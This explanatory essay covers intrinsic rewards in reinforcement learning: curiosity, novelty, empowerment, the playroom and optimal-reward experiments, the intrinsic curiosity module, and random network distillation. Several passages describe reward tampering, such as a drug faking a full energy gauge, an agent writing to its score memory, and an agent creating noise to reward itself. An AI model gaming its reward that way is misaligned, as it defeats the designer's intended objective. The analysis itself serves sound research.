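# What intrinsic rewards are about: the agent's own knowledge or the world

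## Intrinsic rewards, and three senses in which one can be internal

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much as it can of a number called its reward. Whatever the agent interacts with is called its environment. In most applications, the reward represents success at a task that somebody has set, such as scoring points in a video game or putting empty cans in a cleaning robot's bin. This kind of reward is extrinsic, which means it is given for an outcome that matters to the designer or, in an animal's case, to survival. An intrinsic reward comes from the agent's own experience, predictions or options. For example, the agent may receive it for being surprised, getting better at predicting, or reaching a place it has never visited, whether or not this helps with a task.

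Engineers took up intrinsic rewards largely because extrinsic ones can be too rare to learn from. *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2023) illustrates the problem with *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player walks between rooms and picks up keys and torches. The game gives a reward only after a long sequence of specific moves, which an agent exploring at random almost never completes. A small intrinsic reward for each unfamiliar room encourages the agent to keep exploring.

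Psychologists started from the behavior of animals, which act as if they already had rewards of this kind. The 2026 review *How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior* cites experiments in which monkeys gave up rewards for information that had no reward attached, and others in which rats preferred exploring a maze to staying in a home cage with free food.

It is hard to say what such a reward is about. Surprise seems to be in the agent's own head, but it also depends on an event, and the same event won't surprise an observer who expected it. An agent that seeks surprise could be seeking a condition of itself, a kind of event, or a mismatch between the two. Calling the reward "internal" doesn't settle the question, because the word has at least three senses here, and a reward can be internal in one sense but not another.

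### The loop and the world model

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning gives the standard description of the loop in its third chapter, *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. At each time step, the agent receives a description of the state of its environment and chooses an action. One step later, it receives a reward and enters a new state. One of the chapter's examples is a can-collecting robot whose state is its battery charge, high or low. The robot can search for cans, wait for someone to bring it one or, when the charge is low, go home to recharge. It gets a reward of 1 for each can and −3 whenever the battery runs flat and it has to be rescued. An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions in each state, and the agent learns by changing its policy to increase total reward over the long run.

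*Introduction*, the textbook's opening chapter, distinguishes reward from value, which is the total reward an agent can expect from a state onwards. Recharging earns the robot no reward, but a charged battery has value because the robot can then collect more cans. Since values are predictions of reward, asking what an agent is ultimately after means asking about its reward.

Some agents also have a world model, which predicts what the agent will observe next, given what it does. An agent plans when it uses this model to consider possible futures. A model-free agent instead tries actions and repeats those that led to reward.

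A curious agent can use a world model even if it doesn't plan. In the simplest design that *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) describes, a model predicts features of the next observation from the agent's action, and the size of its prediction error becomes the reward. The learner that receives this reward can be entirely model-free, in which case the world model helps produce the reward but isn't used to choose actions.

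### Entropy, divergence and mutual information

Three quantities from information theory often appear in formulas for intrinsic reward. All three are measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2.

Entropy measures how uncertain a variable X is:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a two-headed coin has an entropy of 0. In *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, Belikov (2026) gives an entropy of about 3.32 bits for ten equally likely outcomes.

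The Kullback-Leibler divergence (KL divergence for short) measures how far one probability distribution P lies from another, Q:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x) / q(x)]

If Q is what an observer believed before looking and P is what it believes afterwards, the divergence measures how much looking changed the belief. A change from 50:50 to 75:25 is 0.19 bits, and a change from 50:50 to certainty is 1 bit. The order matters, because a change from certainty back to 50:50 gives an infinite divergence, as the observer now assigns a 50% chance to something it had ruled out.

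Mutual information measures how much one variable reveals about another:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

Here H(X | Y) is the average entropy that remains in X for someone who knows Y. Suppose a sensor reads a fair coin and gets it wrong one time in four. The reading leaves 0.81 of the original 1 bit of entropy, so the mutual information between coin and reading is 0.19 bits. This matches the earlier figure because each reading moves the observer from 50:50 to 75:25 toward heads or tails, and mutual information is the average size of such moves.

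The formulas don't specify whether p stands for the frequencies with which the environment produces its outcomes or the agent's own degrees of belief. The two agree when an agent knows that a fair coin is fair. If the agent wrongly believes the coin has two heads, its uncertainty about the outcome is zero, even though the coin's entropy is still 1 bit. The psychologist Daniel Berlyne drew this distinction between objective and subjective uncertainty in the 1960s, and it is easy to overlook when a reward formula includes the entropy H.

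### The six signals

There are six intrinsic reward signals to classify. Prediction error is the gap between what the agent's world model predicted and what the agent then observed. Learning progress is the fall in prediction error over time. Compression progress is the number of bits the agent saves in encoding its past experience after its model has improved. Count-based novelty is a bonus that shrinks the more often the agent has visited a state. Information gain is how much an observation changes the agent's beliefs about its environment, measured in bits. Empowerment is the maximum amount of information that the agent's actions can transmit to its later observations.

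### Intrinsic does not mean internal

Writers on robots and reinforcement learning have often used "intrinsic" and "internal" interchangeably. The roboticists Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Frederic Kaplan did much to distinguish the two terms. They drew up a typology of the computational approaches in *What is Intrinsic Motivation?* (2007), and wrote in a 2008 follow-up, *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, that "Intrinsic is not a synonym of internal."

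Their example is a child who does his homework thoroughly. If he does it to escape punishment by his parents, the motivation is external and extrinsic. If he does it because he thinks it will one day get him the job he dreams of, the motivation is internal, since nobody is making him do it, but still extrinsic, since the work is a means to something else. Only if he does it because he enjoys finding things out is the motivation both internal and intrinsic. In *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2019) use "internal" and "external" to describe where the reward is located, and "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" to describe why the agent acts.

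Defining an intrinsically motivated activity as one done "for its own sake" gives little help to someone programming a robot, and Oudeyer and Kaplan thought the definition could turn out circular. They went back to Berlyne, who had observed that exploration depends above all on properties such as novelty, surprisingness, incongruity and complexity. He called these properties "collative" because they require collating, or comparing, pieces of information. Oudeyer and Kaplan's resulting definition is that an activity is intrinsically motivating if its interest depends primarily on comparing information from different stimuli, regardless of what the stimuli mean. A programmer can make a robot seek surprise without specifying whether a given channel carries colour or temperature, but to make it seek energy, the programmer must specify which channel is the battery gauge. Looking for surprising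 situations is therefore a typical intrinsic motivation, and looking for food or water is a typical non-intrinsic one.

Others draw the line differently. Aubret and colleagues (2023) call a reward extrinsic when it comes from a static function of the environment that does not depend on the agent's past experience. *How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior* similarly contrasts an extrinsic reward function that stays fixed while the agent learns with an intrinsic signal that changes with the agent's policy. Belikov calls a reward intrinsic when it is computed using only what the agent observes during its lifetime and no hidden properties of the environment.

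These definitions cover different rewards. An animal feels its own hunger, so a reward for relieving hunger seems to satisfy Belikov's condition, but Oudeyer and Kaplan explicitly exclude hunger. In the 2022 preprint of *An Information-Theoretic Perspective*, Aubret and colleagues also describe hunger as an internal but extrinsic motivation, though the published version of 2023 omits that sentence.

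The psychologist Gianluca Baldassarre, quoted in *Learning autonomy in two or three steps*, divides motivations another way. In his account, extrinsic motivations respond to needs that the organism detects in its visceral body, and intrinsic ones respond to levels of skill and knowledge that it detects in its brain. Both kinds therefore respond to something inside the organism. The paper remarks that appraisal of the environment then has no explicit role in motivation, which is odd for a theory meant to explain why animals explore.

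Oudeyer and Kaplan's usage is the safest to follow, and it classes hunger as extrinsic. But their distinction doesn't determine what any particular intrinsic reward is about.

### Three questions about one reward

Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, set out a theory in which hunger and thirst supply the rewards. The body has internal variables, such as its energy level, and each has a set point that is best for the organism. The drive d is the distance of the body's state H from the set point. The reward for an event is the amount by which the event reduces the drive:

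r = d(Hₜ) − d(Hₜ₊₁)

Suppose energy is the only variable and its set point is 10. An animal at 6 has a drive of 4. A meal worth 3 units brings it to 9, so the drive falls to 1 and the reward is 3. If an animal already at 10 eats the same meal, its drive rises from 0 to 3 and the reward is −3.

This reward is internal in the sense that the animal's own body computes it and nobody outside supplies it. However, *Finite Markov Decision Processes* counts rewards as external to the agent even when a body computes them. It treats whatever the agent cannot change at will, including muscles and sense organs, as part of the environment, so the boundary marks the limit of the agent's control, not of its knowledge. Other writers have held that all reward is internal. Under either convention, location is of little use for sorting the six signals, because they are all computed in the agent's own software.

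The second sense concerns which quantities the reward is a function of. The hunger formula contains only the state of the body before and after the meal. It has no term for the berries or for where they grow, so the reward is internal in this sense too.

Most published classifications of intrinsic rewards work at this level. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* sorts them by whether they use predictions, the distribution of visited states, or the relation between the agent's choices and their outcomes, and offers the scheme only as an organisational device. Oudeyer and Kaplan distinguish knowledge-based rewards, which compare predictions with what happens; competence-based rewards, which compare the agent's own goals with what it achieves; and "morphological" rewards, which compare several sensory channels at one moment. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* groups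 empowerment with competence, while Oudeyer and Kaplan count it as knowledge-based. Both define it as the capacity of a channel from actions to later states or perceptions, so knowing what goes into a reward's formula is evidently not enough to tell what the reward is about.

The third sense concerns what has to change for the reward to rise. In this sense the reward is not internal, because the animal has to eat. As Yoshida and colleagues point out, a hungry organism usually cannot restore itself instantly and from within; it has to acquire resources. In simulations, agents with rewards of this kind learned to move their whole bodies as a side effect of controlling their internal states, because the food was somewhere else.

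The object of a reward is whatever has to change for the reward to rise. It can be the agent's cognitive state (its beliefs, predictions, model parameters and memory), the environment, or the fit between the two, as when a reward depends on how well a prediction matches an event. Here the body counts as part of the environment, because a bodily state such as a full stomach is not a belief. Hunger therefore has an object in the world, even though the body computes the reward and the formula contains only the body's own variables.

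### Two tests

The object of a reward can be hard to identify, particularly when the reward depends on several things at once. Two tests, devised for this report to sort the six signals, will help. They are not established in the field.

The dependence test has two parts. First, we change the agent's model or memory while keeping the world fixed, and see whether the reward changes. Then we change the world while keeping the agent fixed, and check the reward again. A reward that changes only in the first part is about the agent's cognitive state, and one that changes only in the second is about the environment. If it changes in both, it is about some relation between the two, and we have to specify which relation.

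The reward for eating when hungry is about the world rather than the agent's own knowledge. If two equally hungry animals eat the same berries, their energy levels rise by the same amount and they get the same reward, even if one expected a good meal and the other expected nothing. If the berries were wax copies, neither animal would get the reward, whatever it expected.

The agent's actions have to stay fixed, along with the world, while its beliefs change. An animal that thinks the berries are poisonous will not eat them, so it will miss the reward because its belief changed its behaviour. This does not show that the reward itself responds to belief.

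The shortcut test is whether an agent could raise its reward by altering only itself or its inputs. Hunger does less well on this test, because a drug could make the body's energy gauge read "full" while the body starves. The computed drive would then fall, and the agent would receive the reward without any food. Points in a video game have the same weakness if the agent can write to the memory that holds the score.

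Hunger is therefore about the world by the dependence test but still open to a shortcut. One interpretation is that the object of hunger is food and the drug is a way of cheating, much as a forged ticket does not change what tickets are for. Another is that the object was always the gauge reading, and food was merely the usual way to change it. The tests do not decide between these interpretations. A reward can do well on one test and badly on the other, because the dependence test covers the case in which the machinery works as it should, and the shortcut test covers the case in which the agent tampers with it. Both tests also assume that one can tell the agent from its surroundings, and Yoshida and colleagues warn that this boundary is often hard to define.

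### Four rooms

To compare the signals fairly, we need a world simple enough to compute all of them by hand, such as the four-room example. Each room isolates one thing that an intrinsic reward might respond to.

| Room | What is in it | What the agent knows beforehand | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A blank wall | That the wall is blank | 1 |
| B | A fair coin flip at every step | That the coin is fair | 1 |
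| C | A panel with one fixed symbol | That it is one of two symbols, equally likely | 1 |
| D | Four doors to four different places | Where each door leads | 4 |

In Rooms A, B and C the agent can only stay and look. In Room D it chooses a door, and the door always leads to the same place. At the start the agent has not visited any of the rooms, but it knows about them as a tourist knows a city from a good guidebook. A room can therefore be new to the agent without being unknown.

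Room A offers nothing and serves as the baseline. Room B provides an endless series of unpredictable coin flips, but the agent already knows everything about the coin except how it will land. Room C contains one fact the agent doesn't know, which it learns permanently by looking once. Room D gives the agent a choice, with nothing uncertain or left to discover.

The method has a precedent in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026), which compares count-based, prediction-error, empowerment and information-gain objectives on one small machine. The machine has an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. At startup the agent must choose between two permanent modes. Inspection reveals whether the alarm will ever ring and then leaves the display dark. Play keeps the display lit, and each button press produces a digit and a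 colour according to a random rule that the agent already knows. Inspection is close to Room C. Play is a mixture of Rooms B and D, because after startup the agent's button determines the digit and a fair coin determines the colour. The four rooms separate chance from control, so a reward's response to each can be seen on its own.

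## The view that every reward comes from inside the agent

Andrew Barto, Satinder Singh and others have argued that every reward an animal receives comes from inside the animal. Barto's textbook with Sutton treats rewards as external to the agent, but the two claims are compatible because "agent" in the textbook means only the part of an animal that learns from reward.

### Splitting the environment in two

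The usual diagram of the reinforcement-learning loop has one box for the agent and one for the environment. The rewards come from a part of the environment called the critic, which gives each state a score. In backgammon, the critic might give 1 for a win and 0 for a loss.

In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Chentanez, Barto and Singh (2004) divided this diagram's environment box into an external environment, which is everything outside the animal, and an internal environment, which contains the critic. For a rat in a maze, this puts the critic in the rat's head, whereas the undivided box seems to put it in the maze.

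Suppose a thirsty rat finds water. The water produces sensations, which pass from the external environment to the internal one. There the critic combines them with the rat's thirst and produces a reward signal. The learning agent receives this signal along with the current state, and decides to keep drinking. The internal environment carries out the decision by moving the rat's muscles, which changes the external environment. The internal environment and the learning agent together make up the organism.

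Some reward signals do not require both an internal need, such as thirst, and an external stimulus, such as water. In *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, Barto (2012) gives a word of praise as an example of an external trigger, and recalling a memory as an example that may need no outside event. In each case, the critic produces the signal inside the organism but outside the learning agent, so the agent lacks complete control over it. Homeostatic agents can still find ways to tamper with their reward.

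The view is easier to accept once we separate rewards from reward signals, as psychologists do. A reward is an object or event that an animal comes back for, such as a food pellet. Neurons in the animal's brain produce a reward signal in response. Reinforcement learning uses "reward" to mean the signal, so the view allows that food pellets come from outside the animal. The signal can even occur without a pellet, since animals that lack nothing will work hard for electrical stimulation of the brain.

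In *Intrinsic Motivation For Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Barto and Şimşek accept that all reward is intrinsic on this model. Calling a reward "intrinsic" then no longer separates it from other rewards, so they instead distinguish between reward functions written for one particular problem and those that help an agent learn to solve many.

### The playroom

Chentanez and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated playroom. It contained a light switch, a ball, a bell, a toy monkey and two blocks, one that turned music on and one that turned it off. The agent had an eye, a hand and a marker, and it could use an object when its eye and hand were both on it. Flicking the switch was easy, but making the monkey cry out took 14 actions, because the bell had to ring while the music was on and the room was dark. The agent needed the light on to tell the blocks apart, then had to turn it off again.

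The designers decided in advance which events would count as interesting, or "salient": changes in light or sound. The first time the agent caused such an event, it began to learn an option, which is a reusable skill with its own policy for bringing the event about. It also began to learn an option model, which predicts where the option will lead from each state. The intrinsic reward for a salient event was

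r = c × [1 − P(event | previous state)]

where c is a constant and P is the option model's forecast. If the light comes on when the model gave it no chance, the agent receives c. If the forecast was 0.9, it receives 0.1c, and a perfect forecast earns nothing. Steps without a salient event earn no intrinsic reward either.

After the light switch surprised the agent a few times, the agent kept going back to it. Repetition improved both the skill and the forecast, so the reward shrank and the agent moved on. It learned simple skills first, then learned complex ones fairly quickly by reusing them. In another experiment, the agent also received an extrinsic reward when the monkey cried. Over 100 repetitions, an agent with both kinds of reward did clearly better on average than one with only the extrinsic reward.

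However, the intrinsic reward may not explain the difference, because the better agent had also been building a collection of skills, which the other lacked. Barto and Şimşek separated the two factors by adding an agent that learned skills without intrinsic rewards. They found that the skills gave a great advantage and that adding the intrinsic reward brought no improvement. Weighting it heavily slowed learning, partly because the agent kept valuing some actions long after they had stopped being surprising.

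Barto and Şimşek also tried rewarding improvements in the option model's estimate of how reliably and quickly the skill reached its goal, using a simplified playroom where turning on the music was the only salient event. This reward helped early on but later became a distraction. They point out that performance on a single task is a poor measure of a reward intended to build skills for many tasks.

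### Searching for the best reward function

If surprise doesn't reliably help with the task at hand, it is puzzling that animals find it rewarding. In the psychologist Clark Hull's theory, all motivation began with bodily needs such as hunger. Anything else became rewarding only because the animal had learned to associate it with relief from those needs, so curiosity would have to be learned.

The evidence went against him. Children explore very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to learn such associations. Learned rewards also fade unless the original reward keeps accompanying them, but the chance to explore keeps its appeal. Rats will cross electrified grids to reach unfamiliar places. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, a later paper with the same main title as the playroom study, Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010) conclude that evolution built these rewards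 in, then ask which rewards it would favour.

Their method separates reward from fitness. Fitness F is a score for an agent's whole life, like the number of offspring an animal has. Reward r is the signal that the agent learns from while it lives. The optimal reward function is the one that gives the highest fitness on average:

r* = arg max E[F(h)], taken over the available reward functions r

Here h is the life history of an agent that learns from r in an environment drawn at random from some set. An obvious candidate for r is a fitness-based reward, which the agent receives only for events that count toward fitness. Since this reward is one of the candidates, the optimal reward cannot do worse than it. The experiments test whether some other reward does better.

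In the first experiment, an agent lived on a 6 × 6 grid with boxes in two of its four corners. Closed boxes contained food. When the agent opened one, it had one time step to eat before the food escaped, and the open box then had a 10% chance of closing at each step. Each meal added 1 to the agent's fitness. The boxes stayed in the same corners during a lifetime but could be in different corners in the next lifetime. Singh and colleagues evaluated 54,000 reward functions under two conditions. In one, food was available throughout a life of 10,000 steps. In the other, life lasted 20,000 steps and the boxes were empty for the first half.

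Barto, Singh and Lewis, in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, give the values of the winning reward functions.

| Food supply | Reward function | Fed, both boxes open | Fed, one box open | Hungry, a box half-open | Hungry, otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout life | Best overall | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 or 0.2 | −0.01 to −0.05 |
| Throughout life | Best fitness-based | 0.7 | 0.7 | −0.005 | −0.005 |
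| Second half only | Best overall | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| Second half only | Best fitness-based | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.01 | −0.01 |

Both of the best overall rewards favour opening boxes. When food was always available, a hungry agent earned a positive reward for opening one. When food came late, it was penalised for opening a box, but less than for any other action, so it played with empty boxes for half its life. By the time the food arrived, the agent had learned where the boxes were and how to open them. It also ran back and forth between the two boxes, because the trip usually took less time than waiting for an open box to close. Agents with the best fitness-based reward mostly stayed beside one box.

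The winning reward achieved higher fitness than the best fitness-based reward, but Singh and colleagues report a "large margin" only over simple fitness-based rewards, which are exactly zero while the agent is hungry. They suspect that much of this margin has little to do with play. A small penalty for hunger makes actions the agent has tried look worse than those it hasn't, so the agent explores more, and simple fitness-based rewards lack that penalty. The best fitness-based reward includes it, which makes it the fairer comparison.

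The second experiment produced a much bigger difference. The agent lived on a 3 × 3 grid of three dead-end corridors, with a worm at the end of one. Whenever the agent ate the worm, a new one appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors. The agent could see a worm only when standing on it, and planned with a model that wrongly treated its current observation as a full description of the world. The candidate rewards combined a term for having eaten with a term for how long it had been since the agent last took the same action in the same place.

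The best combination gave a relatively large weight to the time since the last visit. It improved on the fitness-based reward by several orders of magnitude over lives of 10,000 steps in 200 sampled environments. With the fitness-based reward, the agent usually got stuck, because its model predicted food where it had found some before. An agent that moved at random did better. Singh and colleagues therefore see intrinsic rewards as a way to compensate for an agent's limitations, such as a short life or a bad model. An agent with enough time, a stable environment and a suitable learning algorithm could eventually learn the best behaviour from a simple fitness-based reward.

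### Why a continuum?

In these experiments, the same search selected rewards for eating and for opening boxes because both increased fitness. Singh and colleagues conclude that intrinsic and extrinsic rewards differ only in how directly the rewarded behaviour contributes to evolutionary success. Eating contributes quickly and predictably, while play contributes later, through what the animal learns from it. Even sex only predicts reproductive success, though it does so better than childhood play.

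Barto compares this with applied and basic research. Applied research aims at a specific practical result, while the benefits of basic research are real but distant and uncertain. Someone watching a scientist at work without knowing the context might be unable to tell which kind of research it was.

The continuum also helps explain why typical intrinsic rewards involve novelty or surprise. Evolution can build rewards around an animal's internal environment, including its memory and capacity to predict, because that environment stays much the same from one generation to the next, while the location of food changes.

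The experiments show convincingly that one process can produce both sorts of reward, but they are weaker evidence that no sharp distinction exists between them. The researchers chose which features a reward could depend on, including the state of the boxes and the time since the last visit, so the search could only find rewards that used those features. Even if rewards form a continuum in their distance from fitness, they might divide sharply in some other respect, such as what the critic measures.

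### Body and brain

Baldassarre (2011), in *What are intrinsic motivations?*, also starts from evolution and agrees that extrinsic motivations increase fitness directly while intrinsic ones do so later. But he adds that the learning signals for extrinsic motivations come from bodily needs, while those for intrinsic motivations come from knowledge in the brain.

Baldassarre (2019), in *Intrinsic Motivations and Open-ended Learning*, refines both halves of this criterion. Extrinsic motivations can also monitor resources outside the body, such as the smell of prey or the presence of a mate. In most intrinsic motivations, which he calls epistemic, one part of the brain acquires knowledge, a separate mechanism measures the level of that knowledge or a change in it, and the result affects behaviour or learning. For example, the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, might detect that an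 object is new, which might prompt the animal to handle the object and improve its motor skills.

The two kinds of motivation also change differently over time. Hunger goes away after a meal and returns when blood sugar falls. An epistemic motivation to acquire a particular piece of information tends to disappear for good once the animal has that information, unless the animal forgets it. Unlike the continuum, this distinction gives biologists a difference to look for in behaviour.

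Baldassarre agrees that "intrinsic" doesn't mean "internal", but he thinks intrinsic motivations are more "inward looking" because they measure knowledge. His criterion doesn't cover every intrinsic reward. He puts count-based novelty and empowerment in a residual class because neither measures what a learning component knows, although both can help an agent acquire knowledge or skills.

### Does the location of the critic settle what reward is about?

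We can put two different critics in the same place. Suppose an agent enters Room C of the four-room example, where the panel shows either a star or a circle. The star critic gives a reward of 1 whenever the panel shows a star, and the learning critic gives a reward of 1 for finding out which symbol is there. If the symbol is a star, both critics give a reward on the first look, but only the star critic gives one on the second. If somebody tells the agent about the star before it enters, only the star critic gives any reward, even on the first look.

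The star critic's reward changes with the symbol and not with the agent's beliefs, so by the dependence test it is about the panel. The learning critic's reward depends on what the agent already knows. Both critics are in the internal environment, so their location can't explain the difference. Joseph Butler, an eighteenth-century bishop and philosopher, argued similarly that a desire is not about oneself just because it is one's own.

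The rewards in the experiments differ in the same way. The bonus for opening a box depends on the state of the box, whatever the agent believes. The bonus for returning to a neglected place depends on the agent's record of its own actions, so erasing that record would change the bonus even if the corridors and the worm stayed the same. The playroom reward depends on both an event and a poor forecast of it, so it is about how well the forecast matches the event. All three count as intrinsic on the continuum because each is only distantly related to fitness.

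Barto and his colleagues can reply that they never meant location to settle this. Like Oudeyer and Kaplan, Barto refuses to equate "intrinsic" with "internal". He also distinguishes "informational" aspects of the internal environment, such as memories and beliefs, from "vegetative" ones, such as blood sugar. The diagram can therefore represent the difference between the two critics in Room C, as long as we specify what each one takes as input. This reply is fair, but it makes the distinction depend on the inputs, and the case of hunger showed that inputs aren't always enough.

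The reason an animal has a reward differs from what the reward responds to. Defenders of this view would confuse the two if they appealed to evolution and said that every reward is ultimately about fitness. An agent that opens empty boxes for 10,000 steps gains no fitness in that time, but it still receives the relative benefit of opening them. *How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior* calls the regress that begins when we explain each goal by a further goal the "homungoalus". Fitness can end the regress because it explains an animal's goals without having to be one of them.

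A bolder reply is that all rewards are about the environment, because the learning agent's environment includes everything the critic can respond to. Barto allows this environment to include the animal's memories and beliefs, and even its current policy and world model. The position is consistent, but it makes "about the environment" true of every reward, including one for a change in the agent's own beliefs. We would still need another way to describe the difference between the two critics, which is that telling the agent about the star cancels one critic's reward and leaves the other's unchanged.

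## The view that curiosity rewards the agent's own learning

The learning critic in Room C rewards the agent once, for finding out which symbol is on the panel. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber built a general theory of curiosity on critics of this kind. In *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, Schmidhuber (2010) holds that data are interesting only to a particular observer at a particular time, when they contain a regularity that the observer doesn't know yet but can learn. For example, a times table can interest a seven-year-old, but not her baby brother, who can't learn it yet, or her parents, who already know it.

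Schmidhuber's agents have four parts. A world model predicts or compresses what the agent observes, and a learning algorithm keeps improving that model. A critic measures each improvement and converts it into reward. A reinforcement learner chooses actions with higher expected reward.

Schmidhuber argues that an agent can look for learning in a place it has never been, even though it can't know what it will learn there. In his example, every red box in an environment contains a new geometric pattern that is easy to learn, and every blue box contains random noise. After opening a few of each, the agent can learn to open the next red box without knowing anything about the pattern inside.

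Oudeyer and Kaplan's "knowledge-based" class of rewards is close to this view. *Toward Computational Motivation for Multi-Agent Systems and Swarms* gives a definition of the class by Mirolli and Baldassarre, who describe its measures as "related to the capacity of the system to model its environment". But an agent's capacity to model its environment can enter a reward in more than one way. Latyshev and Panov (2023), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, separate rewards for the model's current uncertainty, such as its error, from rewards for knowledge gain, which is a change in the model between two moments:

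error: r = |s′ − M(s)|

knowledge gain: r = |M(t) − M(t − n)|

Here M(s) is the model's prediction from state s, s′ is the state that followed, and M(t) is the model itself at time t. Only the formula for knowledge gain rewards learning. The error formula rewards the agent for wrong predictions, which helps only if they lead to learning. Still, the best-known curious agents use error, mainly because it takes much less computation.

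### Rewarding prediction error

The simplest way to express prediction error in bits is as surprise:

r = −log₂ p(next observation | current observation, action)

where p is the probability that the world model gave to what then happened. An event that the model thought 50% likely earns 1 bit, one it thought 99% likely earns about 0.01 bits, and one it thought 1% likely earns 6.6 bits. Many systems use the squared distance between the predicted and the actual observation instead.

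Schmidhuber's first curious agents, in 1990, earned rewards in proportion to their model's errors. Looking back, he says this design relied on the optimistic assumption that the model would improve wherever its errors were large. The assumption fails if the errors come from noise or from something too complicated for the model to learn.

Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, give the example of an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. It can't predict where each leaf will be in the next image, so its error stays high and it keeps watching. They wanted an agent that stays curious about things it can control, and about things that can affect it, such as a car with another driver, but ignores everything else. Their solution was the intrinsic curiosity module, which works in four steps:

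1. An encoder network turns the current observation and the next one into short lists of numbers called features, φ(sₜ) and φ(sₜ₊₁).
2. An inverse model receives both lists and guesses which action the agent took between them. The encoder learns whatever features make this guess more accurate.
3. A forward model receives φ(sₜ) and the action, and predicts the next features, φ̂(sₜ₊₁).
4. The agent's reward is the forward model's error, scaled by a constant η:

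r = (η/2) ‖φ̂(sₜ₊₁) − φ(sₜ₊₁)‖²

The movement of leaves doesn't help the inverse model predict the agent's action, so training doesn't push the encoder to represent it. The forward model then never has to predict the leaves, and the agent stops getting reward for watching them.

Pathak and colleagues tested the module in a three-dimensional maze based on the game *Doom*, where the only extrinsic reward was for finding a vest. When the agent started 270 steps away, it always learned to find the vest with the module and never learned to without it. From 350 steps away, the agent with the module succeeded in 66% of runs, and a version that predicted raw pixels never did. The agent with the module still got a perfect score in the 270-step task when random noise filled 40% of the image. When the researchers replaced the curiosity reward with random numbers, no agent reached the vest.

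They also trained an agent on *Super Mario Bros.* without any game reward. It crossed more than 30% of the first level and learned to kill or dodge enemies, probably because dying kept it from reaching new parts of the level. It couldn't get past a pit that requires a precise sequence of 15 to 20 key presses.

On the third level, the agent covered a mean distance of 319 when it reused what it had learned on the first level, but only 98 after further training on the third level with curiosity as its only reward. The researchers explain that the agent reached a point it couldn't pass and had already learned the part before it, so it received almost no reward and its policy gradually got worse. The reward fell because the agent's model of the level had changed, even though the level was the same.

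The module's filter can exclude what there is to learn. In Room C there is only one action, so the inverse model can always predict it without any information about the panel. Predicting the action therefore doesn't train the encoder to represent the symbol, and the agent may get no reward for learning the only fact there is to learn in the four rooms. The same can happen with things that affect the agent but don't depend on what it does, although Pathak and colleagues wanted the encoder to represent them.

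### Playing games without a score

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) tested prediction-error rewards in 54 simulated environments, 48 of them Atari games. The agents received no score while learning and no signal that a game had ended. The researchers removed the end-of-game signal because it can reveal what the designer wants. In *Breakout*, for example, an agent can get a high score just by trying to prolong each game.

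The study compared several ways of turning images into features. Predicting raw pixels worked badly everywhere. Features from an inverse model produced agents that scored higher than a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games. Features from a network with fixed random weights, which had learned nothing, did so in 70%. The learned features had an advantage when the researchers moved agents to new levels of *Super Mario Bros.*

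Beating a random agent is a weak test, but some scores came close to those of agents trained on the game score. This can happen in *Breakout* because each brick the ball destroys earns points and also makes the remaining pattern more complicated and harder to predict. Losing the last life brings back the full wall of bricks, which the agent has seen many times, so an agent rewarded for surprise has to play well.

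Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers are good at arranging new experiences along the route they want players to take. If so, the agents' scores depend as much on the design of the games as on curiosity. Curious agents sometimes did worse than random ones in *Atlantis* and *Ice Hockey*, perhaps because surprises in those games have little to do with the score, or because the agents explored badly. The study also found that an agent that could create randomness, for instance by changing the channel on a television, could reward itself without making progress.

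### Predicting an arbitrary function

A way to avoid predicting the environment's randomness is to predict something that has none. In random network distillation, which Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, introduced a few months later, the agent doesn't predict what will happen next at all:

1. The designers create a "target" network with random weights and never train it. It turns any observation x into a list of numbers, f(x).
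2. A "predictor" network learns to reproduce that list. It trains only on observations that the agent has made, and its output is f̂(x).
3. The agent's reward is the predictor's error, ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖².

Burda and colleagues list four causes of prediction error: too few similar past examples, randomness in whatever the model is predicting, a model without the necessary information or capacity, and training that fails to find the best available model. They want the agent to respond only to the first. Their predictor therefore learns to copy a fixed target network, which always gives the same output for the same observation. The designers can make the predictor powerful enough to do this, so neither randomness nor lack of capacity causes error.

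The first test of the method used images of handwritten digits. The predictor trained mostly on zeros, with a varying number of examples of one other digit. The more examples of that digit it trained on, the smaller its error on new ones. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, agents that received this reward but not the game's score consistently found more than half of the first level's 24 rooms, and one run found 21. An agent that also received the score often found 22 rooms and occasionally finished the level.

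The agents without a score explored more when their expected curiosity rewards continued past "game over". This makes sense, since the end of a game resets the character's position but not what the agent has learned.

However, the predictor doesn't learn about *Montezuma's Revenge* in any ordinary sense, because the target network's outputs are meaningless. Even a predictor that copied them perfectly would not have learned what a key does or where a door leads. The error is useful because it is large for unfamiliar observations and small for familiar ones. Burda and colleagues mention earlier work in which even training a predictor to output zero every time could produce a usable bonus.

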